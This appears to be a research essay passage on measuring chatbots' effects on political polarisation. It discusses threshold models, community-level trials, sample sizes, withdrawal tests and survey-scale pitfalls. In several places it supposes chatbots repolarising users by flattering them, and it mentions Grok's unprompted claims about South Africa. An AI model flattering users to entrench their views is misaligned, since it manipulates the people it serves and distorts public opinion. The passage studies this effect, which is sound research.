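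Polarisation can rise fast because a population has crossed a threshold or because whatever drives it has changed fast. Even daily surveys would not be enough to tell which had happened without a measure of the cause.

### No clear case of a sudden fall

The social compass model is mainly about how polarisation collapses, but none of these studies reports a sudden fall in polarisation on issues. Separation declined slightly between 2020 and 2024.

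The nearest example of an abrupt shift is a brief narrowing of the gap in opinion between racial groups. On the map by Ojer, Cárcamo and colleagues, the average opinion of Black respondents was unusually close to that of the general population in 2008. They suggest that Barack Obama's election may explain this, and cite research in which racial prejudice fell at least five times faster between July 2008 and January 2009 than in the previous two decades. But Democrats and Republicans did not move closer in the same way, and the distance between them grew over the following years.

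Macy and colleagues mention the Great Depression and the Second World War as times when Americans united behind a common cause. The American National Election Studies began only in 1948, too late to show whether opinions on other issues also converged, or how quickly. Researchers have concentrated on explaining the recent rise in polarisation, and may have overlooked sudden falls on single topics or in smaller countries.

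## Measurements that would tell the cases apart

Past surveys can't show whether a population has ever crossed a threshold, so researchers would have to measure the effect of chatbots as it happens. That effect could be negligible, or chatbots could depolarise the population gradually or abruptly. They could also repolarise it by flattering their users, pushing opposed camps in opposite directions or weakening the ties between people.

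The table gives the changes researchers would expect in each case, based mostly on the social compass model. Variance is how spread out people's answers on one topic are.

| Case | Alignment | Conviction | Variance | People who don't use the chatbot | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible effect | No change | No change | No change | No change | Nothing to reverse |
| Gradual depolarisation | High beforehand, and similar until the camps merge | No change, or lower if the chatbot moderates its users | Falls steadily | Move further as more people use it | The change fades |
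| Abrupt depolarisation | Low beforehand and afterwards | No change | Falls suddenly, most on one topic | Move little until enough people use it, then almost as far as users | The change can persist |
| Repolarisation through flattery | No change | Rises in both camps | Rises | Drift back towards their own camp | Reverses if topics are aligned, may persist if they are cross-cutting |
| Repolarisation through opposed chatbots | Rises if each chatbot promotes all its side's views | Users resist other people more | Rises | Drift back towards their own camp | As for flattery |
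| Repolarisation through weaker ties | No change | No change | Rises | Drift back towards their own camp | Reverses only if people resume contact, and may persist even then |

No single measure is enough to tell the cases apart. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* codes each person's statement as −1, 0 or 1 and uses the variance to measure polarisation. An even split between −1 and 1 scores 1, while a population scores 0 whether everyone is neutral or everyone is strongly in favour. The measure also can't distinguish two camps from four, because it covers one topic at a time.

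### Why trials of individuals miss the population's response

Most persuasion trials randomly give some people a chatbot and compare them with others in the same population. If the chatbot also changes opinions indirectly, through conversations between people, both groups change, and the comparison leaves out the change they share.

Suppose a large part of a cross-cutting population uses a chatbot with a pull of 0.05, and social influence is 1.8. While the population is still polarised, a user's opinion moves a little over 1 point out of 100 further than a similar non-user's. After the population jumps to consensus, the difference is only about half a point, because nearly everyone already agrees. A trial run after the jump would therefore find a weaker effect than one run before it, even though public opinion had changed more by then.

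Such a trial does measure the pull, which is an input to the models. In the cross-cutting population, opinions on each topic are 0.71 or −0.71, so their standard deviation is 0.71. A small pull $h$ towards one side of a topic changes the average opinion by $0.5h$, which is $0.71h$ standard deviations. Multiplying an effect measured in standard deviations by about 1.4 therefore gives the pull. The table applies this conversion to the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

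| Result | Effect in standard deviations | Pull (h) | Tips a cross-cutting population at λ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced arguments, all users | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Unannounced arguments, users the chatbot argued with | 0.068 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The conversion is less accurate for large effects. For the last row, the full equation gives a pull of 0.45, which is still far above the 0.13 or so that is the most any balanced four-camp population needs for a jump. That maximum occurs at a social influence of 1.3. Below 1.3, no pull produces a jump.

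Taken at face value, even the small effect in the first row could tip a population at 1.6. But nobody has measured social influence, so the last column can't be compared with any real population. The last row also assumes that the pull continues, whereas the effect of one conversation fades. To exert a pull of 0.5, the chatbot would have to keep having such conversations for months.

Each user in the trial faced arguments against their own view, so the effects would largely cancel out in a balanced population instead of pulling it in one direction. They would still weaken people's attachment to their initial opinions. If everyone in the cross-cutting population faced a pull of 0.05 against their own view on one topic, the threshold would fall from 2 to about 1.8.

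Real pushes may not cancel exactly. The chatbot worked in arguments for universal basic income more easily than arguments against it. It moved opponents 0.057 standard deviations towards basic income and supporters 0.022 away from it. In an evenly divided population, this would leave a net shift of about 0.018 towards basic income. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and the difference could be due to chance, but it shows how an instruction that treats both sides alike can still favour one.

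The estimates are also too imprecise to tell the cases apart. At a social influence of 1.8, an effect of about 0.011 standard deviations is enough to cause a jump, but the trial's standard error was 0.018. A trial could therefore find no significant effect even when the pull was strong enough to cause a jump.

### Treating different shares of a community

To see the population's response, researchers have to vary how many people in a whole community receive the treatment. The next table shows the degree of consensus the model predicts when a chatbot with a pull of 0.05 reaches different shares of a cross-cutting population in which everyone mixes evenly.

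| Share of people who use the chatbot | r at λ = 0.5 | r at λ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The response is proportional to the share and hardly visible when social influence is weak, but it jumps at a share of about 30 per cent when social influence is strong.

Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, ran a trial of this kind with Facebook advertisements before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. They randomly assigned 128 municipalities to campaigns that targeted none, 20 per cent or 80 per cent of the electorate. They divided each municipality into areas of similar size and advertised in one or four of every five areas. The 26-second videos told people how much irregular spending auditors had found in their municipality.

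Where the auditors had found little or nothing, the governing party's vote share in the targeted areas rose by 2 to 3 percentage points under the smaller campaign and by 7 to 8 points under the larger one. In the areas without advertisements, the smaller campaign had a negligible effect, but the larger one had almost as big an effect as in the targeted areas.

Only about 15 per cent of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of a video, so most of the effect probably came from other people. The effects were larger in municipalities where more residents were Facebook friends with each other, which supports this explanation. The researchers found no sign that politicians or the media had reacted to the campaign.

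Either a threshold somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent or a steep, continuous rise could produce this pattern. A trial with five or six different shares would be much more informative. Votes can also change without a change in opinion, because people may support a candidate they expect others to support.

Effects on recipients and on their neighbours can even have opposite signs. In *I'd Be Surprisingly Good for You*, Egorov, Guriev and colleagues (2025) studied leaflets criticising the policies of Javier Milei, who went on to win Argentina's 2023 presidential election. Argentine polling places divide voters between tables, essentially by surname, and publish each table's results. The researchers could send leaflets to voters at some tables and compare those tables' results with results from other tables in the same polling place and from polling places where no voters were sent leaflets.

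A leaflet about Milei's plan for school vouchers reduced his votes among recipients by about 20 per 100 leaflets, but increased his votes among their neighbours by about 30. The campaign therefore helped Milei overall, although it criticised him. Egorov and colleagues suggest that recipients who rejected the message talked about it more. A leaflet about his plan to replace the peso with the dollar had no significant effect.

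The social compass model can't produce this reversal, because everyone in it draws others towards their own view, however strong or weak their conviction, and conviction doesn't change the strength of that pull. The result means that a chatbot trial measuring only users could get even the direction of the overall effect wrong.

### How large a trial would have to be

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations requires a very large sample. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people in each arm of a simple trial is

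$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.034^2}\approx 13{,}600$$

Asking people about the topic several times before the trial reduces the number of people needed. Velez and colleagues did so, which is largely why their standard error was 0.018 rather than the roughly 0.04 expected from their sample size alone. With equally good earlier measurements, about 2,800 people per arm would be enough.

Randomising communities has the opposite effect, because people in the same community resemble each other and each additional interview there adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of variation in opinion that lies between communities. If it is 0.02 and researchers interview 50 people per community, the required sample grows by a factor of $1+49\times0.02$, or about 2. The simple trial would then need 27,000 people per arm, in about 540 communities. Interviewing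 more people in each community would reduce the number of communities needed, but even if researchers interviewed everyone, they would need about 270 per arm, far more than the 128 municipalities in the whole Mexican trial.

A jump would be much easier to detect. At a social influence of 1.8, it would move a community's average opinion on one topic by about 1.2 standard deviations. With an intraclass correlation of 0.02, community averages normally differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, so a community that had tipped would stand out without any statistical test. Researchers should look at the spread of results across communities as well as the average, because a small average effect could mean that every community moved slightly or that a few moved a long way.

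The bigger obstacle is how long the change takes. If 40 per cent of people use the chatbot in the example above, the change would take dozens of units of model time, which means years if a unit is about a month. An eight-week trial would therefore show only a slight drift.

Treating a town also raises an ethical problem, because residents can be affected without agreeing to take part. A trial that removed flattery from a chatbot, or one on a minor local issue, would be easier to justify than an attempt to change a town's politics.

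### Withdrawing the chatbot

Hysteresis is the clearest difference between gradual and abrupt change. To look for it, researchers would raise the share of people who use the chatbot step by step and then lower it, much as Ojer and colleagues did with social influence in their simulations. In the cross-cutting population at 1.8, consensus is 0.05 when the share reaches 20 per cent on the way up, but about 0.86 when it returns to 20 per cent on the way down. If the response is gradual and reversible, both figures are the same.

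Persistence alone is weaker evidence, because people may just remember an argument. In Argentina, leaflets from the first round of the election still had effects in the run-off four weeks later, but this doesn't show that voters sustained each other's opinions. A better test is to compare how quickly the chatbot's effect fades in isolated users and in communities where many people used it. If the effect fades in the isolated users but persists in the communities, influence between people is probably sustaining it.

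There is little evidence on how quickly chatbots' effects fade, even for individuals. Velez and colleagues planned to survey their participants again four weeks after the trial, but cancelled the survey because the initial effect was so small.

### Following the same people

Surveys that interview new people each time can miss many changes in individuals' opinions. Starnini and colleagues describe work by Gestefeld and co-authors, which found that the distribution of opinion in European countries stayed remarkably stable over time even though individuals often changed their minds. Panels, which interview the same people repeatedly, can track these changes, but they typically don't record who talks to whom.

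A panel survey would ask about several topics, how certain people are of each opinion, which chatbots they use and who their close contacts are. It would need to measure certainty separately because the social compass model assumes that extreme opinions are also the firmest. Starnini and colleagues cite an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which participants saw another opinion and could keep their own, adopt the other or compromise. Most kept their own. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence, not on the distance between the opinions. This result conflicts with both the sine rule and bounded confidence.

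Surveys alone can't measure social influence reliably, because friends may change their views together after seeing the same news. Researchers could solve this with a randomised experiment that gives one person in each pair of friends a persuasive conversation and then surveys the other.

If the conversation moves the first friend by 0.36 standard deviations and a tenth of that reaches the second friend, the second moves by 0.036. A simple trial would need about 12,000 pairs per arm to detect this. If the first friend moved by only 0.034, it would need about 1.4 million pairs per arm. A strong, open conversation is therefore more practical for measuring social influence.

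### Launches, bans and outages

Researchers can sometimes use natural experiments, which are changes they did not arrange, and the gradual spread of new media has provided many. Egorov and colleagues cite studies of how Fox News affected American voting and how mobile broadband affected what voters knew about their governments. Enríquez and colleagues cite a study in which radio broadcasts inciting hatred in Rwanda increased militia violence at least as much indirectly as directly.

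A few events could be used to test how chatbots affect politics. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after its data-protection authority intervened. This was a weak test because it came early in the spread of chatbots and people could switch to other products or disguise their location. Grok's unprompted claims about South Africa in May 2025 offered another test, but few opinion surveys cover that subject.

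A chatbot outage could show whether people talk to each other more when the chatbot is unavailable, but it would be too short to show whether polarisation returns. If a unit of model time is a month, consensus in an aligned population at a social influence of 0.9 would fade by about a third of 1 per cent during a one-day outage.

A chatbot that reaches some regions months before others would allow a better comparison, if the regions had been following similar trends beforehand. Surveys would need to be running before the launch. Even then, a company may launch first where people are younger or richer, and their politics may be changing for other reasons.

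### Warning signs before a threshold

The closer a population is to its threshold, the more slowly it should recover from shocks, such as a scandal that briefly unites people. In the social compass model, the recovery time can be calculated from the growth rate that Sampson and Restrepo derived. If everyone's conviction is 1, the effect of a small shock shrinks by about two-thirds in $1/(1-\lambda/\lambda_c)$ units of time. That is 2 units at half the threshold, 10 at 90 per cent of it and 100 at 99 per cent.

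Because shocks last longer near the threshold, their effects also add up. If shocks arrive at random, the variance over time of the average opinion is five times as large at 90 per cent of the threshold as at half of it. The variance in the table of predictions instead measures disagreement between people at one moment.

Both signs can mislead. Aligned and cross-cutting populations slow down in the same way, so slow recovery can precede either a jump or a gradual rise. Mixed convictions can also cause a false alarm by slowing recovery while the population is still far from the threshold. In Sampson and Restrepo's example, where 11 in 12 people have a conviction of 11 and the rest have 1/11, recovery takes about 21 time units even at half the threshold. A population with equal convictions would be that slow only at about 95 per cent of the threshold.

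The warning signs can also fail to appear. A cross-cutting population at a social influence of 1.6 recovers in 5 time units, which wouldn't look alarming, yet a pull of 0.046 can tip it. A chatbot that spread quickly could supply that pull before anyone had observed a recovery.

Survey noise makes detection even harder. With 1,000 respondents, random sampling alone shifts the average by about 0.03 standard deviations from one survey to the next, roughly as much as the chatbot shifted it in eight weeks. Ecologists and climate scientists, who have used these signs for longer, have seen both false alarms and collapses without warning. No one has established how often the signs fail for public opinion.

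### When models and survey scales mislead

Even good data may not show which model is right. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tested four models on the European Social Survey, which has asked many of the same questions every two years or so since 2002. They fitted each model to the earlier surveys and used it to predict each later survey from the one before. The score was

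$$V=1-\frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of predicting no change}}$$

so a perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than assuming no change scores 0.

The researchers chose six questions on which answers had changed noticeably, including British attitudes to immigration and Finnish satisfaction with democracy. All four models scored around 0. The fitting procedure had usually picked settings at which people hardly influenced each other, so the models just repeated the previous survey's results. On data the models had generated themselves, the same procedure worked well for three of the four. The fourth was so random that it often failed to reproduce its own results.

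Two of the four were bounded-confidence models. The social compass model wasn't one of the four, and it might do no better. But a population in a stable state shouldn't change much until something disturbs it, so in ordinary years it is hard to forecast more accurately than by predicting "no change". The launch or withdrawal of a widely used chatbot would be a more demanding test, because the models make different predictions about what would follow.

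Survey scales are a further difficulty because researchers usually code each step as one point, even though the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" may be smaller than the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". In a simulated example in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (Carpentras and Quayle, 2023), the same people's opinions formed a flat distribution on one scale, a single central peak on another and two opposed peaks on a third, although all three scales ranked people in the same order, apart from ties.

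The same problem appears in real data. Researchers built two scales of trust in science from overlapping sets of questions in a survey of more than 140,000 people. Starting a bounded-confidence model from one scale instead of the other changed the predicted average opinion by up to 26 per cent of the scale in some countries. For a few countries, the model predicted a positive view of science with one scale and a negative view with the other. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020) shows that a change of scale can turn one model into another.

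The social compass model is vulnerable to this problem because it calculates both orientation and conviction from the coded answers. Suppose four equal camps have opinions of 0.3 or −0.3 on the petrol tax and 0.8 or −0.8 on military service. The model predicts a gradual change with a threshold of 0.97. If another survey words its answers so that the same people, with the same opinions, score 0.55 and 0.89 instead, the model predicts an abrupt change with a threshold of 1.44.

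Carpentras and Quayle suggest agreeing on a standard scale, or estimating the spacing between answers along with the rest of the model. Researchers can also test predictions that don't depend on the spacing. For example, if a community gives different answers at the same level of chatbot use depending on whether use is rising or falling, changing the spacing can't remove the difference.

### What chatbot companies could provide

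Companies hold much of the missing information, including when they changed a model or its instructions, which users received each version, and how often people in each region discuss a given topic. Anthropic's count of political conversations shows that a company can publish such figures without releasing anyone's messages. Regular counts by region and topic would let researchers match changes in chatbot use to changes in opinion.

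Companies could also rerun users' old questions on each new version of a chatbot to see whether its slant or flattery had changed, and for which users. Velez and colleagues used a similar method, rerunning users' opening messages under different instructions to see how the replies changed. Outside auditors can send test questions, but only the company knows what its users actually ask and what its chatbot has stored about them.

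The most useful step would be to randomise updates by region. Companies often test new versions on randomly chosen users, but these tests, like other trials of individuals, do not measure how whole communities respond. If companies instead released an update in randomly chosen towns first and told researchers the schedule, ordinary surveys could measure that response.

Company records would still lack the opinions of people who don't use chatbots and the conversations between people. Starnini and colleagues point to data donation, in which volunteers give researchers their records. If panel members donated their chatbot histories and some of their friends joined the panel, one dataset would contain the chatbot's push and the changes in both the user's and the friends' opinions.
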